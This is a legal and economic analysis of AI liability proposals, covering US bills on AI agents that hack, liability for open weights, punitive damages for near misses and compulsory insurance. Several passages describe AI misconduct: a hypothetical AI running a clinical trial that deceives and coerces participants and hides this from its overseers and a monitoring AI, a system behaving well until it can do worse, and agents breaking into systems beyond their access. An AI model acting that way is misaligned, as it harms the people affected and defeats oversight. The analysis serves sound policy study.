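On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses hacking by AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is poorly suited to such hacking because even its rule on reckless damage requires intentional access. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), no court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

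According to MeriTalk, the bill sets different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them.

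In the example, the start-up knowingly ran the agent, so the dispute would be about recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A court could hardly judge whether software was reckless, so the word presumably describes the start-up's own conduct. Hawley explained his plan that way, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The start-up would likely be liable if it had seen earlier break-ins in its logs and kept the agent running, but it might not be if it had merely forgotten to check them.

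The developer's test is closer to negligence, although Hawley also wrote of companies that design agents recklessly. Frontier developers commonly test their models for hacking ability, so most will know about that ability, and the argument will be over which safeguards were reasonable. For civil claims, the test improves on current law. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, a plaintiff would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access while it was happening. But Murphy also wants the heads of AI companies to face prison, and serious crimes normally require more than carelessness. A drafter could keep "reason to know" for damages and require recklessness for imprisonment.

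The bill would not help the suppliers if the agent had harmed them without hacking, for example by sending their payments to someone else.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the bill as introduced on the day of the announcement. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November, and it will lapse with the current Congress in January unless it becomes law first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. This may help Murphy if he reintroduces the bill, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

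### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader text, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, on 18 March 2026. Its liability title repeats the AI LEAD Act almost word for word, so it too includes some claims that require a failure to take reasonable care and some that don't. Under the second kind, a developer would have to pay for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken all possible care.

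A plaintiff who claims that a design is defective must normally show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The court may also infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. Changes that only reduce risk don't count as substantial modifications.

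The start-up's fine-tuning probably wouldn't qualify, because a developer that sells a general-purpose model expects customers to adapt it to jobs like bookkeeping. The start-up also didn't intentionally misuse the model, so it would usually owe nothing under Blackburn's draft, even if it gave the agent far too much access. The suppliers could still sue it for negligence under state law, which the liability title overrides only where the two conflict. The gap is strange because the start-up could have prevented the loss with a simple approval step. A drafter could fill it by making deployers liable for careless configuration and supervision.

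If the start-up did instead make a substantial modification, and both companies contributed to the loss, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is hard to interpret, because a jointly and severally liable party normally owes the whole loss, not a portion. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) summarises the rule simply as joint and several liability, but a court might well limit each company to its share.

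If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, a separate rule in the draft lets the court make the deployer pay everything the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, but may recover little. The draft has no matching rule that makes a developer pay for an insolvent deployer, so the suppliers' recovery could depend on which company failed.

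| Rule | Suppliers collect if only the start-up is insolvent | Suppliers collect if only the developer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its share | $35 million | $15 million |
| Joint and several liability | $50 million | $50 million |
| Blackburn's draft, if the court limits each company to its portion | $35 million | $50 million |

The stand-in rule could also reach people it wasn't meant to cover. The AI LEAD Act has the same rule and defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes. Read literally, the Act would let a court hold a home user liable for an insolvent developer's defective model. Limiting the rule to businesses would avoid this.

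Blackburn would also make some contract terms unenforceable. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, and neither company could do so in its terms and conditions. The ban doesn't mention promises to reimburse the developer, so a developer might argue that its "solely responsible" clause is such a promise and is still enforceable. A drafter who wants each company to bear its own share of liability should expressly ban these promises, at least when the developer was at fault.

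The text has no legal force. Blackburn's office called it a discussion draft in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Barnes & Thornburg noted on 24 March that she had not formally introduced it. Readers can mistake it for an introduced bill because it has the standard heading of one, with the number left blank.

### Openly released weights

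Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that experts at a congressional panel in October said liability may be harder to establish once several parties have modified such a model.

Liability for a downloaded model is easier to assign when a business uses it. If a hospital downloads a model, retrains it and uses it on patients, the patients know whom to sue. The hospital can also examine and alter the weights, which it couldn't do with a model on the developer's servers, so it is fair to expect more from the hospital. Under Blackburn's draft, the hospital might also be liable in place of a foreign developer that an American court couldn't reach, which could make a free foreign model expensive to use.

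Liability is much harder to divide when a criminal misuses a model. Suppose somebody strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and republishes it under a false name, and a thief uses it to empty bank accounts. The original developer can't see the thief's requests, cut off his access or withdraw the model. Since nobody can identify the modifier and the thief has spent the money, the victims must either recover their losses from the developer or bear them themselves.

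Supporters of developer liability can point out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible and that the developer was the last party able to prevent the harm. Before release, it could have removed the safeguards itself to see what the model would then do. Exempting developers that publish weights would also reward the wrong behaviour. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users and block criminals, yet it would still face lawsuits that a company publishing its weights could avoid.

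However, a developer that gives its model away earns little from it directly, so even modest expected damages could outweigh its reasons to publish. Researchers would then lose models whose inner workings they can study without a company's permission, and small businesses would lose models they can adapt cheaply. The liability could also last a long time. Blackburn's draft lets victims sue within four years of discovering the harm and its cause, with no final deadline, so weights published in 2026 could lead to a lawsuit in 2040.

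The argument from research is weaker for a model with dangerous capabilities, because the developer can give the weights to selected researchers without publishing them. But the developer might not select its critics, and independent research is most valuable when the developer doesn't want to hear the results.

Neither American text handles this case well. If an open licence allows any change, the developer has arguably authorised the removal of the safeguards, so whoever removed them wouldn't count as a substantial modifier under Blackburn's draft. The developer could then remain strictly liable if the original model was defective, because a developer escapes liability only when a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm.

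The term "reasonable safeguards" in the Hawley and Murphy bill is hard to interpret for a model that anyone can alter. If courts demand safeguards that users can't remove, developers may have to stop publishing models that can hack, since they have no reliable way to build such safeguards. If courts accept removable safeguards, a developer could comply by adding one that criminals will quickly delete.

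A more workable rule would judge how careful the developer was when it released the model. The court would ask whether the developer tested the model with the safeguards removed, and whether releasing it gave criminals much help they couldn't already get from other models. The developer would not be liable for failing to monitor or recall a model it no longer controls. If it tested the model properly and had good reason to expect little added risk, it would owe nothing, and the people the thief robbed would bear the loss.

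## Charging for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe

Dividing the damages among several companies doesn't help when the harm exceeds what they could pay together. A model that helped somebody kill a million people would bankrupt its developer, and most of the victims' families would collect little or nothing. A worse disaster might leave no working courts to sue in. Gabriel Weil calls such harms practically non-compensable. No court can make a company pay for them afterwards, so the threat of damages for the disaster itself does little to prevent it.

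Ramakrishnan gives an example of how this distorts a company's decisions. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. A strictly liable developer will choose the more profitable release, because an accident would cost it everything it owns either way. That choice adds $40 billion of expected harm without increasing what the developer expects to pay.

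Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in near misses, when something smaller than a catastrophe goes wrong. The damages would equal the expected harm of the catastrophe that the company risked. In Ramakrishnan's example, they would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, which would give the developer a financial reason to choose the safer release.

### The clinical trial

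Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part. It hides this from the people in charge and from a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. A system willing to deceive its overseers might have done far more damage if it had waited for a better opportunity.

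Suppose that 100 participants each lost $100,000, so their compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The punitive damages are meant to change the company's behaviour, so they can be 200 times the compensatory damages, a ratio that would be strange if they were payment for an injury. For this purpose it also doesn't matter who gets the money, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) discusses sending part of it to an AI safety fund.

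A legislature would have to decide how large a harm must be to count as uninsurable and so be covered by punitive damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil says that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. With a $1 trillion cutoff, a developer with $20 billion that runs a 1% risk of a $100 billion harm would expect to pay only a fifth of the expected harm, and punitive damages wouldn't make up the difference because the harm is below the cutoff. Weil would start with a low cutoff and raise it for any company that proves it can insure for more, which would mostly close this gap.

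### The formula

The clinical trial has one group of victims with identical injuries. For other cases, Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the clinical trial. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. EP measures how much preventing this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable injuries. In the clinical trial, EP and EA are equal, so only the first two terms matter.

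It matters that CT is an *expected* amount, because a company may run a catastrophic risk without ever having a near miss. Suppose that when the company deployed its system, there was only a 10% chance that participants would be hurt and win in court. The expected compensatory damages were $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million the participants actually lost. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that $1 million, so each would get a tenth of N, or $200 million, and the company would owe $20 billion in total. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion is an expected payment of $2 billion, which equals the risk the company imposed on everyone else.

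However, when Weil explains how a jury could estimate CT, he describes it as the harm "the system has actually done", which is $10 million. The total award would then be only $2 billion, and since the company would have had a 10% chance of paying it, its expected punitive damages would be $200 million. If the company could halve the catastrophic risk for $500 million without changing the chance of a near miss, society would gain $1 billion. But the company would save only $100 million in punitive damages, so it would skip the precaution. Weil's $20 million for each participant is therefore correct only if the near miss was certain to happen and to end in an award.

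| Chance of a near miss that ends in an award | Award if CT is the actual harm | Expected payment | Award if CT is the expected harm | Expected payment by a developer with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $200 billion | $200 million |

A drafter should define CT as the compensatory damages that the company could have expected, at deployment, to pay. This accounts for near misses and for victims who never sue. After the July 2026 intrusion, for example, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing.

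The bottom row of the table shows a problem that no definition can solve. If near misses are rare, the award needed to compensate may exceed the developer's assets. A developer with assets A can't pay the full charge unless the chance of an award is at least N/A. Some risks are too large for this scheme even when a near miss is certain. Weil mentions a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so for eight billion people the expected harm would be $80 billion, even ignoring future generations. A developer with $20 billion would gain nothing by halving that risk, because a near miss would take everything it owns either way.

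### Why the kind of injury matters

A company that faces enormous damages for one kind of injury will work hardest to prevent that injury. Weil therefore wants the largest awards to go to plaintiffs whose injuries can be prevented by precautions that also reduce catastrophic risk. He measures how closely the two reductions are linked with an elasticity. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

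Suppose the clinical trial system also confused milligrams with micrograms and gave another 100 people the wrong dose, costing them $10 million. Fixing the unit confusion would hardly affect the risk of a catastrophe, but stopping the system from deceiving people might reduce it a lot. If the elasticities are 0.1 for the dosing errors and 0.9 for the deception, the average is 0.5. If both lawsuits were certain, the people who got the wrong dose would share $200 million in punitive damages, and the people the system deceived would share $1.8 billion. Without the weighting, each group would get $1 billion.

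The weights don't change the $2 billion total, but they matter because juries will measure N badly. A company may therefore find it easier to avoid the injuries that lead to awards than to convince a jury that its system was less dangerous. If juries could measure N perfectly, the company could lower its punitive damages only by reducing N, and the weights would hardly matter.

The formula is flawed here because it compares each injury only with the average. If the dosing errors were the only injuries, EP and EA would both be 0.1, and those victims would receive the whole $2 billion. The company would have a huge incentive to fix its units. A statute should require a substantial link between the injury and the catastrophic risk before a court can award anything for that risk.

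### Legal obstacles

After an AI accident, plaintiffs will rarely be able to prove the malice or recklessness that courts normally require for punitive damages. Weil argues for dropping this requirement because it fits badly with one of the main reasons for punitive damages, which is that compensation alone often deters too little. State courts and legislatures can both change the rule. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and would affect the whole of tort law. A statute that applied only to AI would avoid the second problem.

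The constitutional limit on punitive damages is harder to remove, because a legislature can't repeal it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages that Utah's highest court had approved on top of $1 million in compensation. It held that the award violated due process, and said that few awards with a ratio of punitive damages to compensation above single digits would be constitutional. If a court capped the ratio at nine to one, the clinical trial participants could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

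Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Although this resembles a near miss, the Court explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff. Most of the harm in an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff, so this limit may be a worse problem for Weil than the ratio.

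A legislature might do better to call the charge a civil penalty and have the company pay it to the state. The penalty would not depend on the plaintiffs' injuries, though it would still have to comply with the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

### Estimating the risk

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe was 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%. In the clinical trial, the award would then be $200 million, $2 billion or $20 billion, respectively. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check these estimates against. Trout expects them to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and he worries that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety measures.

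Weil suggests that model evaluations could help estimate the risk. For each way that a system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so, and then the chance that it would do so if it could. If these are 10% and 2%, the chance of a catastrophe by that path is 0.2%. Adding up the paths gives a minimum for the total risk, since evaluators will not have thought of every path.

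The jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at deployment, given what the company knew or should have known. Weil argues that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But he also says evaluators should use the failure only to choose which paths to study, not to raise the probabilities they assign to those paths. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system tricked sick people into a drug trial will find this difficult.

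Weil doesn't think juries have to be exact. A company will still expect to pay the right amount if juries are as likely to err too high as too low. For example, if half of juries would put the risk at 0.02% and half at 0.38%, the average award is the correct $2 billion. This argument holds only if the company can pay the higher award. A developer with $2 billion would pay either $200 million or $2 billion, an average of $1.1 billion, so even unbiased juries would deter it too little.

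Weil also points out that a regulator has to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, to decide how strict its rules should be. But a regulator can sometimes choose a sensible precaution without a precise estimate. Requiring developers to test whether a model will deceive its overseers, for example, makes sense whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, although he sees no strong reason to think they are. But he also suggests that the clinical trial system in his example may have revealed itself because it had narrow goals, planned only a short way ahead or understood its situation poorly. A more capable system might have none of these weaknesses and behave well until it could do something much worse, so near misses might become less likely as models become more dangerous. The scheme also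 fails if managers believe that near misses are unlikely, even if they are wrong, because they act on what they expect.

Under Trout's alternative, the government would charge developers a fee for each large training run, without needing a near miss first. It would base the fee on a survey of experts about the risk, and pay respondents more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, which in theory rewards honesty. Weil would require insurance to deal with overconfident managers.

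A company might also prevent the visible failures without reducing the larger risk. It could, for instance, train its system never to deceive people in clinical trials, without changing how it behaves when more is at stake. In principle, Weil's formula removes any financial benefit from doing this. If the company cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but the catastrophic risk stays the same, the award doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, and the expected payment remains $2 billion. But a developer with only $20 billion couldn't pay the larger award, so its expected payment would fall to $1 billion, even though it had only made a warning less likely.

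Companies can also keep near misses out of court. Ramakrishnan notes that victims will find it harder to prove which model a criminal used if he downloaded it than if he used it on the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests. Larger damages would give developers a stronger reason to publish the weights, which is often the more dangerous choice.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties for failures that are easier to prove. A developer that had injured someone might owe extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or hadn't employed independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. A court could apply these rules without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A manager might also fear losing his own house even if the company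 was already certain to go bankrupt. Ramakrishnan still doubts that these penalties would overcome companies' incentives to avoid learning about their risks.

### Gambling to survive

Ramakrishnan's other objection is that a company may take a large risk between an accident and the judgment, which could be years later. If the company expects to go bankrupt, it has little left to lose, and the risk might earn it enough to survive. He calls this gambling for resurrection.

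Suppose a developer has $20 billion and expects to owe $30 billion. It can release a well-tested model that will certainly earn $5 billion, or rush out a more powerful one. The rushed model has a 20% chance of earning $25 billion, and otherwise it earns nothing and does $10 billion of harm.

| | Well-tested model | Rushed model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit before damages | $5 billion | $5 billion |
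| Expected new harm | $0 | $8 billion |
| Expected value left for the owners | $0 | $3 billion |

With the well-tested model, the developer would have $25 billion and still go bankrupt. If the rushed model succeeded, the developer would have $45 billion, and the owners would keep $15 billion after paying the damages. If it failed, the owners would be no worse off than with the well-tested model. They would therefore prefer to rush, even though this is much worse for everyone else.

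Ramakrishnan makes this argument about tort liability in general, but it is a particular problem for Weil's scheme. Under ordinary rules, the clinical trial would cost the developer $10 million, which would not threaten a large company. If punitive damages were scaled up because near misses are rare, it could cost $20 billion. The developer would then be desperate for money just after learning that its system deceives people.

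Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule reduces the temptation because the developer might win and may fear that new recklessness would turn the jury against it. The prospect of a government bailout doesn't remove the temptation, since executives could still lose their wealth and status if the company failed. A drafter who adopts Weil's punitive damages should therefore also let a court or regulator restrict new releases while a large claim is pending. Letting the company pay over many years would also help, because owners who expect to keep something have a reason not to risk it.

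## Requiring insurance and limiting liability

Under compulsory liability insurance, a developer must buy a policy to compensate anyone it harms. The developer pays for the policy every year, whether or not anybody gets hurt, whereas it pays punitive damages for a near miss only after something has gone wrong.

### How compulsory insurance works

Insurers charge more for riskier customers, and they can refuse to sell a policy to a developer that won't take precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication. Trout imagines AI insurers requiring protection against prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email or web page hijacks an AI agent.

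Weil wants the required amount of insurance to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. He expects insurers to be more cautious than developers. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy would have to persuade its investors to set aside enough money to cover the liability, or else not deploy the model.

A simple formula for the premium is

premium = (1 + k) × p × L

where p is the chance of an accident in a year, L is what the insurer would pay, and k covers the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up with $100 million in assets runs an agent with a 1% chance per year of doing $2 billion of harm to strangers. A $5 million precaution would halve that risk. Without insurance, the start-up can't lose more than its $100 million, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 and it skips it. If it must insure the whole $2 billion and k is 25%, the premium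 is $25 million. The precaution would cut that to $12.5 million, so the start-up takes it.

This only works if the insurer notices the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays at $25 million and the precaution saves the start-up nothing, when it would have saved $500,000 without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. One remedy is for the insurer to pay only after the company's own assets have run out, which Trout says Weil prefers.

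A drafter also has to decide when the developer must have insurance. Weil's requirement starts at deployment, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A requirement meant to cover such accidents should start before a developer tests dangerous capabilities.

### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose five developers each buy the $2 billion policy, and the insurer thinks the yearly chance of an accident could be anything from 0.1% to 5%.

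| Chance of an accident per developer per year | Premium | Average time between accidents among five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | 200 years |
| 1% | $25 million | 20 years |
| 5% | $125 million | 4 years |

If the insurer charges $25 million and the true chance is 5%, it will lose an average of $75 million a year on each policy. It won't be able to correct the mistake quickly from experience. Ten years without an accident would make 5% look doubtful, since there would be only an 8% chance of such a record if that figure were right. But the chance would be 61% if the true figure were 1%, and 95% if it were 0.1%, so the insurer still couldn't choose between those two. By then, the developers would also be selling very different models.

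Insurers usually respond to this kind of uncertainty by charging high premiums or excluding the risk. Trout expects them to ask for more than 10% of the maximum payout, which would be over $200 million a year for each developer in the example. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the maximum payout.

Trout thinks even crude insurance premiums would be useful. An insurer that can't judge a developer's safety work can still base the premium on how many customers the developer has and which industries they are in. The developer would then have a reason to deploy its model less widely, although not to make it safer. This may help if competition is pushing companies to release models too quickly, but careful and careless developers with similar customers would pay the same premium.

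Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they have thought of them. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber policies came to only 32% of premiums that year. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised insurers, and affordable terrorism insurance disappeared until the government stepped in. Pandemic lockdowns also surprised insurers that covered business interruption. Trout therefore suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

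### Trout's conditions

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard only when companies are already taking too little care, for reasons an insurer could correct, and the insurer finds it worthwhile to correct them.

He expected the main reason in frontier AI to be that developers are judgment-proof, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He considered a $20 billion liability, roughly the most any company can insure commercially. Alphabet and Microsoft could easily pay that, but he thought it might bankrupt Anthropic, whose annualised revenue he put at about $2 billion. This worry has since weakened, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

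Trout gives more weight to the race for customers, to overconfidence, and to the industry's shared reputation, which one company's disaster could ruin. He thinks these problems are worst for catastrophes that harm third parties. He sees little need to require insurance for small accidents that harm customers, because competition already gives developers a reason to prevent them.

His conditions for the insurer are harder to meet:

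| What helps insurers reduce harm | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, so the insurer can afford to study each one | Yes, if the law covers only the leading developers |
| Policies above about $100 million, which get much more of an insurer's attention | Only if the law requires them |
| Accidents rather than crimes | Partly, since criminals can misuse models |
| Clear, stable and preferably strict liability | No |
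| Technology that changes slowly | No |
| A specialist insurer, ideally one that its customers own | Not for catastrophes, but a law could encourage one |
| Little competition between insurers, so that one that funds safety research keeps the benefit | Likely, if the required policies are very large |

Strict liability is on the list because it gives insurers less reason to cut their costs by helping customers win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurance, where insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach. Hiding evidence of carelessness is much less useful under strict liability, because the company has to pay whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry might also oppose better safety standards, since courts could then expect more of all its customers.

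Trout would require only the leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, with coverage of perhaps $2 billion or more per developer. The policies couldn't exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Weil, by contrast, is willing to let developers set aside their own money. That works well if the developer understands the risk, because a developer with $100 billion that insures itself has plenty to lose. But if its managers are overconfident, their own subsidiary is unlikely to correct them.

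It isn't clear who would sell these policies. After talking with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, charging 6–10% of that amount a year. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make existing insurers provide joint cover if the developers don't. His employer sells AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

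Separately, Trout proposes making developers' liability strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents that harm strangers. The developer would owe no more than a fixed amount, and victims couldn't sue anybody else. Because only one company would be liable, insurers wouldn't have to reserve money for several defendants in the same disaster and could offer that company more cover.

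The drawback of exclusive liability is that deployers don't pay for their own mistakes. The start-up that let its bookkeeping agent read old passwords, for example, could have prevented the break-in more cheaply than the developer. A law could let the developer recover some of the money from a careless deployer while still giving victims only one company to sue.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power already has a system much like this. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what reactor owners owe after an accident and to make sure victims can collect up to that limit. Owners bear all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents.

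The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the layers for an accident at one large reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
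| Anything above $16.3 billion | Victims, unless Congress provides money | No set amount |

The primary insurance cost an average of $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3% of the maximum payout, far below the prices Trout expects for AI. The owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount.

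The system worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no American accident has exhausted the first layer of coverage, so the second is untested. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, involving three reactors, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

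Price-Anderson also shows that sharing the cost of accidents may not be enough to make companies watch each other. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but Trout notes that reactor owners didn't set up a serious system of mutual inspection until after Three Mile Island. They then founded an institute to inspect plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The insurer now uses the inspections to set premiums.

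The shared layer would be difficult to copy for AI. It raises $15 billion from fairly small contributions because there are 95 reactors. If there were only five frontier developers, each would have to promise $3 billion to raise the same amount. A catastrophe might also damage all of their businesses just as the payments fell due.

### Weil's objection to a liability limit

Weil thinks Price-Anderson is the wrong model for AI. He argues that society can rely on regulation to prevent the largest nuclear accidents because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems. So he wants AI developers to bear the largest losses themselves or through private insurance. In his view, limiting liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

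The earlier example of the $300 million precaution supports him. A developer that could pay for the whole $100 billion harm would take that precaution. With a $16.3 billion limit, the same developer would skip it, because halving the 1% risk would reduce its expected liability by only about $82 million. The limit would change nothing for a developer with $10 billion in assets and no insurance, which couldn't pay more than the limit anyway. A liability limit therefore weakens incentives most for rich developers, which are also the most able to train frontier models.

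Trout replies that a high enough liability limit would do little harm, because companies and their insurers probably stop adding precautions once the possible damages are large enough. This may be true of a company that would lose its customers after any serious accident. The argument is less convincing for precautions that mainly reduce the size of a catastrophe, such as a way to shut down a model that is already spreading, because once the damage reaches the limit, the company saves nothing in liability by preventing more.

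A legislature can require insurance without limiting liability. The insurer would pay up to the amount of the policy, and the developer would pay the rest from its own assets. This keeps the premium affordable and leaves a rich developer's own money at risk. The best reason to add a limit is to get something for victims in return, such as strict liability and a guaranteed fund. A bill that grants immunity merely for publishing safety documents gives victims neither.

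### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

In 2001, Texas passed a law that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental damage they couldn't pay for. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set each producer's premium based on its finances and safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded. If small producers had been relying on bankruptcy to escape liability, the law should have affected them more.

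After the law took effect, small producers had substantially better environmental outcomes and produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records, while some expensive drilling, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. An earlier version of Boomhower's paper reports that the requirement immediately pushed about 5% of producers out of business. Among the smallest 80% of those that remained, oil production fell by about 4%, while the largest producers were unaffected.

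The Texas study is good evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce the judgment-proof problem. But Texas had thousands of wells and a long record of accidents, and most producers needed cover of only $25,000 to $250,000. The study also suggests that an AI mandate could push small developers out and leave the market to a few large ones. In Texas the large companies were safer, but we don't know whether that is true in AI.

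The second study is about underground fuel tanks, which can leak into the water supply. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created funds to help owners meet this requirement. Those funds didn't charge more for riskier tanks. Michigan later closed its fund, so its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

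Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of data on individual sites to measure the effect of this change. The 2009 version of the paper estimates that private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and produced a benefit of more than $400 million. Insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, which gave owners a reason to close or replace them early.

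The comparison shows that premiums can change behaviour when they reflect the risk. It doesn't show that private insurance is better than none, because the alternative was a public fund. A related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), argues that insurance can work where other policies fail, because small companies escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore rules that require them to manage their risks.

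Trout counts the tank study as evidence that insurance can reduce catastrophic pollution. But the benefit works out to only about $130,000 per leak. Insurers had thousands of leaks to learn from and could judge a tank's risk by its age and construction. An AI insurer would have no comparable way to tell which model might help someone make a pathogen. The study is therefore more useful for judging insurance against common accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than against catastrophes.

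### The market for AI insurance

Until recently, most companies' insurance policies did not mention AI. A developer might have one policy for professional mistakes, another for injuries and property damage, and a third for cyberattacks. Courts tend to rule for the customer when a policy's wording is ambiguous. By late 2025, brokers told Trout that these policies would probably cover most AI accidents up to then.

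Insurers have started to remove this accidental cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company that renews its policy may therefore lose cover it had a year earlier. Policies already exclude most catastrophes, since they almost always leave out warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for a single mistake. If one faulty update leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

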